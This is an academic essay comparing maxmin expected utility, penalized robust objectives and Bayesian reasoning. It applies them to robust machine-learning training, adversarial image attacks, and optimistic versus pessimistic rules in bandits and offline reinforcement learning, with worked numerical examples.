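Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision maker misspecification neutral if she follows her models whenever they agree on which option has the higher expected utility. The doubter in the top row isn't neutral, because she would take a sure 4 over a bet that is worth 5 under her only model. Her doubt also depends on the stakes. If both options shrink to a tenth, she takes the bet, which is now worth 0.49 to her against a sure 0.40. An MEU bettor never switches like this, because the same model remains her worst case when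 the payoffs shrink. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an axiom forbidding such switches, which MEU satisfies, would make their decision maker trust $Q$ fully. In training, multiplying every loss by ten can change which parameters a penalized objective selects unless the designer also adjusts $\lambda$, but it has no effect on the selection under a hard set.

This classification is awkward for ordinary DRO. A designer who draws a ball around a single reference model would probably say that she fears misspecification, and Andrews and colleagues count hard sets among the criteria for someone with that fear. The axioms of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, however, require some penalty on every unstructured distribution, and distributions inside the ball carry none. She can satisfy the axioms by treating everything in the ball as a structured model, but that makes her ambiguity-averse and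 neutral about misspecification, the opposite of what she intended.

### Where the pessimism comes from

All the models available to the designer are false, but that fact does not settle which rule she should respond with. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call their approach "purely normative" and derive the formula from axioms on preferences, as Gilboa and Schmeidler did for MEU.

The decision maker has two rankings. The first ranks one option above another only if its penalized value is higher under every structured model, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second determines her choices and must rank every pair. An axiom named caution connects them: if the first ranking does not place an uncertain option at least level with a sure one, she takes the sure one. For example, suppose two models put the chance of winning a bet at 0.4 and 0.6, making the bet worth 2.91 under one and 4.77 under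 the other. The first ranking leaves the bet and a sure 4 unranked, so by caution she takes the 4. The axiom assumes that she avoids disputed odds and gives no reason why she should.

Caution has no role when there is only one model, but the value of the bet still falls from 5 to 3.80. A Bayesian can agree that one half is surely the wrong probability and still ask why she should lower it. If she thinks errors are equally likely in either direction, the average of the possible winning chances is one half, and she values the bet at 5. To get 3.80 just from knowing that the probability is wrong, a decision maker has to count only the possible errors that would hurt her.

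A designer can have good reasons to give more weight to model errors that hurt her than to errors that help her. If she picked the best-looking of many candidates, the optimizer's curse makes her estimate likely to be too favorable. Large losses may also do more harm than small ones do good, in which case the exponential loss is her real loss. A Bayesian can accept both reasons, and neither follows from misspecification. A designer who has neither reason needs a normative defense of caution about errors in her models, rather than of caution about unknown odds.

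Early economic work on robust control also did not separate aversion to misspecification from ambiguity aversion. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, presented robust control as a parsimonious way to specify the set of distributions in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, and Giordani and Söderlind (2004) named the Ellsberg paradox as its motivation. Under the main criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, being more averse to misspecification is provably equivalent to being more averse to uncertainty in general. Still, there is some support for separating the two. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Aydogan and colleagues as evidence that the distinction matters for how people choose. It also describes taking the worst case over models as only one way, the most prudent, to complete the first, incomplete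 ranking.

In their published article, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer a less extreme alternative to taking the worst case over models. The decision maker puts prior weights on the structured models. Since she doesn't believe any of them is true, they interpret each weight as her probability that the model fits the truth best. She has two penalties, $\lambda$ for departures from each model and $\xi$ for departures from her weights. As $\xi$ shrinks to zero, her criterion returns to the worst case over models.

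Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, takes up a case they left open, in which the two penalties are equal. He proves that the penalties merge into a single penalty around the average of the models in this case and no other. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6 and both penalties at 10, the bet is worth 3.80, the same as with a single model at 0.5. If $\xi$ is 1 instead, the bet is worth 3.46, while a bet to which both models assign a chance of one half is still worth 3.80. She now prefers the bet on which the models agree, although the average chance is the same. This is Ellsberg's pattern with agreement among models in place of known odds, and it lets an observer estimate the two penalties separately.

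So a designer who says she fears wrong models but doesn't otherwise dislike disputed odds can act consistently with that by setting the penalties equal. She can't also take the worst case over her list of models, because that values the two bets differently, at 3.80 and 2.91.

### When the truth lies outside the set

The penalty has a practical advantage over a hard set. Andrews and colleagues derive a bound that holds at every distribution, which for the bet becomes

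$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]\ \ge\ V(f)-\lambda D(p\,\|\,q).$$

If the true chance of winning is 0.20, the penalized bound guarantees an expected payoff of at least 1.87, and the actual one is 2. The ball of radius 0.111 guarantees 2.69 if the chance is at least 0.27, and nothing if it is lower. The penalized bound weakens gradually, but it also guarantees nothing if the truth gives any probability to something that the reference model rules out, such as prompts in a language missing from the training data, because the relative entropy is then infinite.

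When the true probability lies outside the set, a worst-case model can do better or worse than an ordinary one. In the example of the eight raters in ten, where the set ran from 0.72 to 0.88, the worst-case language model gave answer A a probability of 0.72 and the ordinary one gave it 0.80. The worst-case model has the lower expected loss whenever the true probability is below about 0.76. If the raters' real agreement drops to 0.50, its loss is 0.80 against 0.92 for the ordinary model. If agreement rises to 0.95, its loss is 0.38 against 0.29. The worst-case model therefore gains from an unforeseen shift only if the shift is in the direction it was already trained to guard against.

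## Worst-case training against real and imagined opponents

A designer can expect her data to shift in ways that hurt her model if someone is trying to make that happen. Spammers rewrite their messages until a filter lets them through, so the filter receives the messages it handles worst. Rainfall doesn't react to a flood model. The worst-case formula maximizes over distributions in both cases, but only the filter has an opponent who does the maximizing.

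### An opponent who moves second

Suppose that an opponent sees the designer's parameters $x$ and then picks, from all the distributions he can bring about, the one that makes her expected loss highest. Call his reply $P^*(x)$. If she is sure that he will do this, she knows which distribution each choice of parameters will lead to, and her expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*(x)}[\ell(x,Z)]=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)].$$

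Someone who minimizes expected loss, with a single belief about how her opponent behaves, minimizes the worst-case objective without needing any particular attitude to ambiguity.

The same reasoning makes sense of the usual choices at Ellsberg's urn if the host fills the urn after hearing the bet and wants to keep his money. He would put in no red balls if the bet was on red, and no yellow balls if it was on black-or-yellow. The bettor's chance of winning would then really be zero on red and one third on black-or-yellow, so a Bayesian would prefer to bet on black and on red-or-yellow. She would not be violating the sure-thing principle, because it concerns events whose chances don't depend on the choice of bet, and here her bet changes the chance of a yellow ball.

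### A bet on a coin of unknown bias

Nate Soares, in *Knightian Uncertainty: A Rejection of the MMEU Rule*, and the posts that led up to it, discusses a bet in which it matters a great deal whether the opponent exists. (Knightian uncertainty is another name for unknown odds, and Soares works on the theory of rational agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) The bettor pays $0.50, calls heads or tails, and receives $1.10 if she is right. All she knows about the coin is that its chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Her expected gain in cents is:

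| Chance of heads | She calls heads | She calls tails | She calls by flipping her own fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −6 | +16 | +5 |
| 0.5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| 0.6 | +16 | −6 | +5 |

Under MEU, either call is worth −6 cents, so she declines. A Bayesian who gives heads and tails even odds values either call at +5 cents and plays.

If the bookmaker has several coins and picks one after hearing her call, the bet really is worth −6 cents, and the Bayesian declines it too. If the bias was fixed beforehand and is unrelated to her call, at least one of the two calls is worth 5 cents or more, whatever the bias. The bookmaker knowing the bias doesn't hurt her as long as she chooses the side. If he offers only one side, though, she should consider whether he picked it because of what he knows.

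A bettor who isn't sure which situation she is in can put a probability $s$ on the bookmaker switching coins against her and give even odds otherwise. The bet is then worth

$$-6s+5(1-s)=5-11s$$

cents, and she should take it if $s$ is below 5/11, or about 45 percent. The MEU bettor behaves as though $s$ were 1. Evidence that nobody can touch the coin would lower a Bayesian's $s$, but it does not narrow the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so the MEU valuation stays at −6. Soares objects to this more than to the caution itself. He is happy to play defensively when there is an adversary, but a maxmin chooser has to do it forever, however kindly nature treats her.

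He extends the point with a tennis match between a strong and a weak player, where the bettor has no idea which is which. If the match is already over, the right probability that a given player won is either 0 or 1. If she puts both numbers in her set, she will refuse to bet on either player, even at a billion to one, although nobody can change the result in response to her bet. A defender of MEU would reply that this set is foolish, and that she ought to use the range of chances she would have given before the match. That is fair, but it means that whether the rule gives sensible advice depends on how she picks the set.

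MEU also doesn't protect an agent against bad outcomes in general. In another of Soares's examples, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 in one box and $10 in the other. Drawer A loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, but MEU recommends it because its rare prize gives it the higher expected value in the worse box. The imagined opponent chooses only the box, and MEU averages over the chances within it. For the same reason, a model trained on the worst distribution can still fail terribly on individual cases if they are rare under every distribution in the set. Soares thinks fear of ruin should be represented in the utilities.

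A designer whose data don't react to her choices therefore needs some other reason to train on the worst case, such as having to promise someone a limit on the loss. The optimizer's curse is the closest thing she has to a real opponent, because searching for the lowest estimated loss favors models whose loss is underestimated. But this effect depends on how many models she searches over, and it is small when she compares only two.

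### Calling by the flip of a coin

The last column of the table shows how the bettor can avoid depending on the unknown odds. If she flips a fair coin of her own and calls whatever it shows, she is right half the time whatever the bias, and her expected gain is 5 cents. The economist Howard Raiffa proposed this hedge in 1961 in reply to Ellsberg.

It works against an opponent only if he fixes the bias before he sees the call. Write $v_H(p)$ and $v_T(p)$ for the values in cents of calling heads and tails when the chance of heads is $p$. The two orders of play give

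$$\min_p\Big[\tfrac12 v_H(p)+\tfrac12 v_T(p)\Big]=5,\qquad \tfrac12\min_p v_H(p)+\tfrac12\min_p v_T(p)=-6.$$

On the left, the opponent must choose one bias to use against both possible calls. On the right, he waits for her call and picks the worst bias for it, so the flip gains her nothing. If a bookmaker has to choose his coin before she calls but can guess her habits, the flip is worth 11 cents to her, whether or not she is a Bayesian.

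Economists describe the same difference by asking whether the randomizing happens before or after the uncertain facts are settled. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) model a decision maker who values a coin flip that comes after, because it evens out her payoffs, but dislikes one that comes before. Suppose a flip decides whether she bets on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing, and she knows neither city. Either way she ends up with a bet at unknown odds, and now she has two climates to worry about. Their axioms make this preference coherent. But if the coin doesn't react to her, her chance of winning is one half in either order, and a bettor who cares about the order is treating the coin as though it could react to her.

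Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion Making under Uncertainty*, proved that such hedges can help in DRO. For every worst-case criterion in a broad class, they construct a decision problem in which some randomized decision beats all the deterministic ones. A Bayesian never strictly gains by randomizing, because an average of expected utilities cannot exceed the largest of them. The construction uses an urn with balls of $K$ colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour, then loses a dollar if the ball drawn has that colour and wins a dollar otherwise. If she makes a fixed choice, she is certain to lose in the worst case, since all the balls might be that colour. If she picks the colour by rolling a fair $K$-sided die, she loses with probability $1/K$ whatever the urn contains, so with ten colours her expected gain is 80 cents.

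The gains can be large in problems more like business decisions. In one of their examples, a manager must pick one of five projects, and the distributions in the ambiguity set can worsen the projects' odds only within a shared limit. The best single project has a worst-case expected value of $0.50 million. Drawing lots among three of the riskier projects raises the worst case to $1.48 million, because the shared limit keeps any distribution in the set from badly worsening the odds of all three at once. But if the original estimates of the odds are right, the lottery is worth about $2.31 million on average and the best single project $3.06 million. She should give up that $0.75 million if she faces a saboteur who has a limited budget and can't see the draw, but otherwise she is hedging against an opponent who doesn't exist.

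Delage and colleagues also show that randomizing doesn't help when both the criterion and the set of options are convex. Roughly, this means that the decision maker can blend any two options into one that is at least as good as a lottery between them. If the coin bettor may split her stake, she can put 25 cents on heads and 25 on tails and collect 55 cents for certain. A language model that outputs probabilities for labels can blend in the same way. Outputting 0.76 gives a lower loss, on either label, than the average from tossing a coin between 0.72 and 0.80. Separate projects or routes don't blend like this, and the parameters of two neural networks usually don't either.

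The hedge works only if the bettor sticks to the result of her coin flip. Once the coin has come up heads, calling heads is again worth −6 cents under MEU, and she would rather walk away. Delage and colleagues suggest having a third party carry out the decision or agreeing to a penalty for deviating. A Bayesian with even odds needs neither, since the call is worth 5 cents to her before and after the flip.

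### A habit carried over to the urn

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the difference between real and imagined opponents to explain why people make Ellsberg's choices. Most bets outside the laboratory come from someone who knows more than the bettor or can change the odds. Their examples include horse races, used cars and political strategies. A habit of avoiding unknown odds serves people well there, but subjects in an experiment also apply it to an urn that nobody will tamper with. On this account, the choices are mistakes of a familiar kind and don't require a new theory of rational choice.

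This explanation is more useful in practice than one that appeals to taste, because we can use it to work out when caution should go up or down. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite advice from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks investors are too bold when the other side knows more than they do and too timid when the other side is equally ignorant. An investor with a fixed distaste for unknown odds would be equally cautious in both cases.

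Their main evidence is an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007). Among subjects who could correctly reduce a two-stage lottery with known odds to a single probability, 96 percent were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95 percent of those who could not were averse to it. This suggests that ambiguity aversion is associated with trouble handling probabilities. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, point out that a later study by Abdellaoui and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker link.

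Kuzmics and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the question more directly. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept a standard on which a choice is rational if the chooser doesn't regret it after the analysis is explained to her. Kuzmics and colleagues let subjects choose between betting on white from an urn with 49 white balls in 100 and betting on either green or yellow from an urn holding only those colours in unknown proportion. Some could also choose Raiffa's hedge, in which a coin toss picks green or yellow, so the bet wins half the time. A third party tossed the coin after the draw. Before choosing, some subjects watched two short videos. One explained why the hedge wins half the time whichever ball is drawn, and the other explained that the odds are unknown again once the coin has landed.

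| | Chose white without videos | Chose white after both videos |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on offer | 37% | 23% |
| Hedge not on offer | 45% | 58% |

When the hedge was available, choosing white was a mistake even under MEU, yet 23 percent still chose it after both explanations, which looks like a habit. Without the hedge, the explanations did not reduce the share choosing white, which rose from 45 to 58 percent. With about 60 subjects in each group, that rise could be chance, but if people had chosen white because of a misunderstanding, the share should have fallen. The videos didn't address the possibility of a rigged urn, so the experiment didn't test the habit itself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's account probably covers some of the people who avoid unknown odds, while others seem to avoid them on reflection.

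### Attackers that exist and attackers that don't

Adversarial training has the best claim of any worst-case method to a real opponent. An attacker makes small changes to an input, such as an image, until a classifier gets it wrong. Write $(z,y)$ for an image and its correct label, and $B(z,\epsilon)$ for all the altered images within distance $\epsilon$ of $z$. The designer solves

$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\epsilon)}\ell\big(x,(z',y)\big)\Big].$$

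The maximum represents an attacker who sees the finished model and then chooses the change to the image that most increases the model's loss. A Bayesian who expects every image to come from such an attacker would therefore use this objective. The designer's threat model is the list of changes she allows the attacker to make.

Real attackers can ignore the list. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the accuracy, in percent, of image classifiers trained against different attacks:

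| Trained against | Unaltered images | Limited total change to pixel values | Pixels shifted in position | Limited change to each pixel | Colours altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited total change only | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| The worse of total change and shifted pixels | 86.2 | 58.7 | 57.2 | 11.2 | 43.1 |

The classifier in the top row holds up well against the attacker it was trained for but fails almost completely against one who shifts pixels. Adding that attack to the training fixed this weakness, but accuracy against small changes to each pixel fell from 28.4 to 11.2 percent. Against an attacker who can use whichever of the four attacks works, the two classifiers got 1.2 and 11.0 percent right. Both were trained against the worst case, but over a smaller set of attacks than this attacker can use.

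Many attackers are also weaker than the formula assumes, because they can't inspect the model. They prepare the altered image on their own model and hope it fools the target too. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors of faked video against attacks made this way, using three families of attack and two datasets. Training on a variety of attacks and stand-in models helped. It helped much less when the attacker's and defender's data came from different datasets, and in some of the worst-matched cases the measured benefit was negative.

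The designer also usually doesn't know how strong an attack will be. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) puts a probability distribution on the attack strength $\epsilon$ and averages over it, while still taking the maximum over the attacker's alterations. This is the objective of a Bayesian who is unsure how strong her attacker is but sure that he will do as much damage as he can.

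Natural changes in the data need separate treatment. Cameras improve, hospitals admit different patients, and a background that went with a label in the training images stops doing so. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) treats robustness to such shifts as separate from robustness to attackers, and builds on earlier work that found a trade-off between the two. A designer who trains a model against an attacker to prepare it for a new camera may therefore protect it from an attacker who doesn't exist and make it less accurate on the new camera's images.

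## Optimism in exploration and pessimism with fixed data

When a learning system can keep collecting data, its designers usually make it favour the options it knows least about, as though those options were as good as the evidence allows. When the data are fixed, designers usually make the system avoid the same options. If worst-case rules expressed a dislike of unknown odds, it would be strange for the same people to reverse them from one task to the next. This reversal is the best evidence from practice for the instrumental reading, but a single attitude might still produce both habits.

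### Two routes

A delivery firm has sent 1,000 vans by route A, and 600 arrived on time. It has sent only 4 by route B, and 3 arrived on time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that after $n$ independent tries the true rate exceeds the sample rate by more than $r$ with probability at most $e^{-2nr^2}$. The same bound holds for falling short of it. Setting the probability to 5 percent gives a radius of

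$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | 1,000 | 4 |
| Sample rate | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Radius | 0.039 | 0.612 |
| Lower bound | 0.561 | 0.138 |
| Upper bound | 0.639 | 1 (a rate can't be higher) |

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks B, the option with the highest upper bound, and the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule picks A, the option with the highest lower bound. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual explanation that UCB adds a bonus to encourage exploration, while LCB subtracts a penalty to guard against overestimation when exploration is impossible.

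The two intervals form an ambiguity set. The LCB rule is MEU over that set, and the UCB rule values each option by its highest expected payoff over the same set. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) defines both bounds this way, as the smallest and largest rewards that a confidence set allows. At the urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, someone who used the UCB rule would bet on red rather than black, because the chance of red could be as high as two thirds and the chance of black is exactly one third. She would also bet on black-or-yellow rather than red-or-yellow, because black-or-yellow could be certain to win and the chance of red-or-yellow is exactly two thirds. Both bets reverse the usual choices, and together they violate the sure-thing principle, as the usual ones do. So if each rule revealed its user's attitude, designers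 would be ambiguity-averse with fixed data and ambiguity-loving when they explore.

### Which mistakes get corrected

Suppose that B's true rate is 0.40. A firm that follows the UCB rule keeps sending vans by B until B's upper bound falls below A's. If B's results run at their average, that takes about 34 more vans and costs about seven late deliveries. If B's true rate is 0.80, the UCB firm finds a better route. The LCB firm stays with A, learns nothing more about B, and gives up about 200 punctual deliveries in every thousand. (Practical algorithms also demand more confidence as the rounds accumulate, so that an unlucky start can't rule out a good option for ever.)

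The general argument takes two lines. Let $\mu_*$ be the true rate of the best option and $b_*$ its radius, let $U$ be the option that the UCB rule picks and $L$ the one that the LCB rule picks, and suppose that every interval contains the truth. Then

$$\mu_*-\mu_U\le 2b_U,\qquad \mu_*-\mu_L\le 2b_*.$$

For the UCB rule, the best option's true rate is at most its upper bound, which is at most $U$'s upper bound. $U$'s upper bound is at most $2b_U$ above $U$'s true rate. The argument for the LCB rule is similar but uses the lower bounds. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) treat the LCB inequality as folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

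An optimist can therefore lose a lot only on an option he knows little about, and each try of that option shrinks $b_U$. A pessimist can lose a lot only if he has little data on the best option. His own choices will never reduce that loss, but bad options that have been tried only a few times do him no harm.

If the firm has to choose one route for a year's contract, it can't correct a mistake, so the reason for optimism no longer applies. But fixed data are not a reason for pessimism either, because choosing A when B's rate is 0.80 loses 200 deliveries in a thousand, the same as choosing B when its rate is 0.40.

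Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, give a reason, which they call spurious correlation. Suppose there are twenty side routes besides A, each tried four times and each with a true on-time rate of 0.40. The chance that at least one of them was on time in three or more of its four tries is 98 percent, so a firm that picks the highest sample rate will almost certainly abandon A for a worse route. The LCB firm won't, because even a perfect record in four tries has a lower bound of only 0.388.

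This is the optimizer's curse again, and uneven data make it worse because the options with the fewest tries have the most extreme averages. With only one such side route, the chance of being misled falls to 18 percent. The example also assumes that the side routes are poor. If their true rates were mostly 0.80, the firm would do well to choose one of them, but the LCB rule would keep it on A.

### What the theory supports

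Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose a sequence of actions that earns a high total reward. In the offline version, the designer has only a log of past behaviour, such as medical records or recordings of human drivers. Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the reward an action will lead to and subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty of that estimate. The penalty "simply flips the sign" of the bonus that designers use for exploration.

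They proved that the resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the penalties that the best policy would incur along its own path. For a class of problems with linear structure, this bound matches the lowest shortfall any algorithm can guarantee, up to factors that depend on the size of the problem. They concluded that pessimism is minimax optimal.

A few months later, Xiao and colleagues showed that minimax optimality doesn't single pessimism out. They studied rules that pick the option with the highest value of

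$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the sample mean of option $i$ and $n_i$ the number of times it occurs in the log. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, a positive one gives an optimistic rule, and zero ignores uncertainty altogether. For any fixed counts, they proved that every such rule with a moderate $\alpha$ has the lowest possible worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor. The least-tried option determines how large the worst case is, and no rule can extract more information about it than the log holds.

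They then tried a finer standard, under which an algorithm must come within a constant factor of the best achievable regret in every environment. No algorithm meets it, because one that does well in some environment does arbitrarily worse than a rival in another. The LCB rule does better if the log covers at least one good option. The UCB rule does better if the log covers the bad options and misses the good ones, because it then chooses untried options. In their simulations with two options, each rule did better in half of the cases. As the number of options grew, LCB did better in a rising share of randomly drawn cases.

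The pessimistic rule, LCB, did better than the optimistic and neutral rules on only one of the criteria, which compares the regret in each environment with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value there. By that measure LCB is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the other two rules can do arbitrarily worse. The criterion allows large regret where the log contains little data on the best option, so it suits a designer who thinks the people who made the log mostly chose well.

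Xiao and colleagues also write that a user whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms has to choose pessimistically. They call this reassuring but go on to look for a justification based on regret, which would not depend on the user's preferences.

The two optimality results are compatible. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, explain that Rashidinejad and colleagues' later work in favour of pessimism fixes in advance how well the log covers the best policy, whereas the 2021 analysis does not. Under that condition, the LCB rule is optimal for a wide range of logs. It is not optimal for choices among separate options when the best option makes up more than half of the log. In that case, copying the most frequent choice without looking at the rewards works extremely well.

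### Both rules in one run

Many systems start from a log and then go on learning. Sentenac and colleagues, including Szepesvari, who also worked on the 2021 paper, compared optimism and pessimism in this setting. They measured regret against the best option and against the logging policy, which is the mix of choices that produced the log. The second measure matters to a firm that doesn't want a new system to do worse than the old one.

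| | Regret against the best option | Regret against the logging policy |
|---|---|---|
| One round left, log concentrated on a few options | Both have the best worst case, up to log factors | LCB better |
| Far more rounds than the log has entries | UCB better | UCB better |

Their algorithm switches between the rules using an exploration budget. Each pessimistic choice adds to the budget, and the algorithm makes the optimistic choice whenever the budget is at least as large as what that choice might lose relative to a safe baseline. They proved that it does almost as well as the better of the two rules, on both measures, at any horizon. Chandak and colleagues extended the method to options that share features, so that trying one gives information about others.

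A program of this kind may score an option by the bottom of its interval in one round and by the top in the next because the size of the budget has changed, although almost nothing about the option has. It is hard to interpret this switch as an attitude to unknown odds. The designers did choose to protect the user against doing worse than the old system, but that is caution about losses relative to the status quo, not about ambiguity.

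### Whether one attitude could produce both

A Bayesian whose prior for each route is worth 20 earlier tries, 10 of them on time, estimates the route's on-time rate as (successes + 10) / (tries + 20). This gives 0.598 for A and 0.542 for B. For a single delivery she takes A, as the LCB firm does. With 1,000 deliveries to make, she can send the first 100 by B and then use whichever route looks better. She expects to lose about 6 on-time deliveries during the test and gain about 13 over the other 900, so she explores. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and she has no attitude to ambiguity in either.

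Her caution about B in the single delivery comes from the prior, which lowers her estimate of B's rate from the sample rate of 0.75 to 0.542. With a prior that weights all rates equally, she would estimate it at 0.667 and choose B even for a single delivery. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, argue that adding a penalty on top of a good prior is a mistake. They judge a policy by a bound that its regret stays below with high probability, and show that penalizing uncertainty can raise this bound even in very simple problems, because an uncertain option may also turn out to be much better than expected.

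Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, go further and recommend a single Bayesian method, Thompson sampling, for both tasks. It draws one possible world at random from the agent's current beliefs and takes the best action in that world. In the example, it would choose B about 29 percent of the time. They prove that it has the kind of guarantee UCB has online and the kind LCB has offline. But Thompson sampling would choose B just as often for the last delivery, when the Bayesian would take A, so their result is about a useful algorithm that keeps Bayesian beliefs, not about an expected-utility maximizer.

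An MEU chooser who counts punctual deliveries and uses the intervals in the table as her ambiguity set can't produce both behaviours. Her set contains the case in which A's rate is 0.561 and B's is 0.138. In that case any plan that uses B even once does worse than always using A, so she never tries B, however many deliveries remain. She might explore if her set contained priors instead of fixed rates. Suppose each prior is equivalent to twenty earlier tries, with anywhere from 8 to 12 of them on time. For a single delivery she uses A, because under the harshest prior B's rate is only 0.458. Under that prior, testing B on 100 vans would lose about 14 punctual deliveries and gain about 24 if she had 10,000 deliveries to make, so she could accept the test. With 1,000 deliveries the loss would exceed the gain under that prior, and she would decline a test that the Bayesian accepts.

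A designer who minimizes her largest regret over the intervals in the table does switch. For a single delivery, A's largest regret is 0.439, which occurs if A's rate is 0.561 and B is always on time. B's largest regret is 0.501, so if she has to choose one route outright, she takes A. Over 1,000 deliveries, always using A could leave her 439 on-time deliveries short of the best route. If she tests B on 100 vans and then keeps whichever route has done better, her largest regret is about 50. The same worst-case rule and ambiguity set therefore lead her to be pessimistic when she chooses once and to explore when she can learn from earlier deliveries.

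Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, combine the worst case with Bayesian updating more directly. In each round, their method constructs the belief that maximizes a measure of regret minus information gained, then uses the posterior from that belief to help choose an action. The method needs no prior, and its regret guarantee is as good as the standard one for Thompson sampling with a known prior. Nobody holds the beliefs it constructs, and it discards most of each one after a single round.

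A Bayesian, some maxmin expected utility (MEU) choosers and someone who minimizes the largest regret can all use the upper confidence bound (UCB) when exploring and the lower bound with fixed data. Switching between the rules is therefore compatible with a stable attitude to ambiguity, and nobody can infer a designer's attitude from which bound she uses. The switch does count against a normative reading on which she ranks plans by their lowest total reward over the same confidence intervals in both tasks, because such a designer would never use the UCB rule. If she justifies both rules by their worst-case regret, her position is consistent, but a Bayesian can still ask why she doesn't average that regret over the rates she thinks likely.

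## The case that maxmin choice is rational when probabilities are unknown

A Bayesian who asks a designer why she doesn't average over the rates she thinks likely takes for granted that she has views about which rates are likely. Defenders of maxmin choice say that she often has none worth relying on. Gilboa and Marinacci describe John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol who can buy extra insurance against heart disease. They entered his medical data into five online risk calculators and got these chances of developing the disease within ten years:

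| Calculator | John's risk |
|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 25% |
| American Heart Association | 25% |
| National Cholesterol Education Program | 27% |
| University of Maryland Heart Center | 50% |
| Medical College of Wisconsin | 53% |

Unlike forecasts of global warming or the next financial crisis, these estimates rest on many independent cases. John could average the estimates and get 36 percent, but he has no particular reason to weight them equally, so the average would be the kind of arbitrary prior that Gilboa and Marinacci distrust. They also summarize an argument by Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a Bayesian asked for a belief may never answer "I don't know".

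Getting from there to choosing by the worst case takes a further step, and the attempts to supply it differ a good deal.

### Axioms about mixing options

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin choice. In their setup, two bets can be mixed by tossing a coin to determine which one pays, after someone has drawn the ball from the urn. Under the independence axiom from the standard theory of choice with known odds, a bettor who prefers $f$ to $g$ must also prefer a toss between $f$ and any third bet $h$ to the same toss between $g$ and $h$.

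Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only where $h$ is a sure payoff, and call the weaker axiom certainty independence. They add uncertainty aversion: if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a toss between them at least as much as either. They had to weaken independence because the MEU bettor at the urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones violates the full version.

| What a fair coin mixes in | Value of the bet on black | Value of the bet on red |
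|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10/3 | 0 |
| A sure payoff of 4 | 11/3 | 2 |
| A bet on yellow | 5/3 | 10/3 |

Mixing each bet with a sure payoff preserves the preference for black over red, but mixing each with a bet on yellow reverses it. Red and yellow together make up exactly two thirds of the urn, so the bet on yellow cancels the unknown part of the bet on red, which a sure payoff can't do. Certainty independence is a stronger assumption than it looks, though, because it rules out the relative-entropy penalty, whose user may refuse a bet at high stakes and take the same bet at a tenth of the stakes.

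The theorem also uses some less disputed axioms, such as that she can rank every pair of options and that she prefers an option that is better whatever happens. Her preferences satisfy all the axioms if and only if she ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Her preferences determine that set uniquely.

A Bayesian satisfies all of these axioms. Her set contains a single distribution, and she is indifferent to the coin toss that uncertainty aversion allows others to like. So the axioms don't require anyone to be ambiguity-averse. The economist Klaus Nehring makes this complaint about the whole literature in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), where he writes that declaring the usual choices at the urn acceptable gives the chooser "a friendly pat on the shoulder" and does little else.

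The theorem also doesn't show that the set represents what she believes. Suppose an MEU bettor's set puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone else thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and gives three quarters of the weight to the worst chance in that range and one quarter to the best. Both value a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.4, and they agree on every other bet on the coin, so we can't tell from their choices which of them has the wider doubts.

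Another problem for a designer is that the theorem derives a set of distributions from her preferences, whereas she starts by writing down a set, such as the chi-squared ball of radius 0.04 around the raters' labels. Her ranking will satisfy the axioms whatever set she writes down, so they can't help her choose one. They do show that, on the normative reading, she would have to defend uncertainty aversion.

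### Unanimity and caution

An economist who takes "I don't know" seriously might drop a different assumption, that a rational person can rank every pair of options. Truman Bewley did this in 1986. On his unanimity rule, the decision maker holds a set $\Pi$ of distributions and prefers $f$ to $g$ only if all of them agree:

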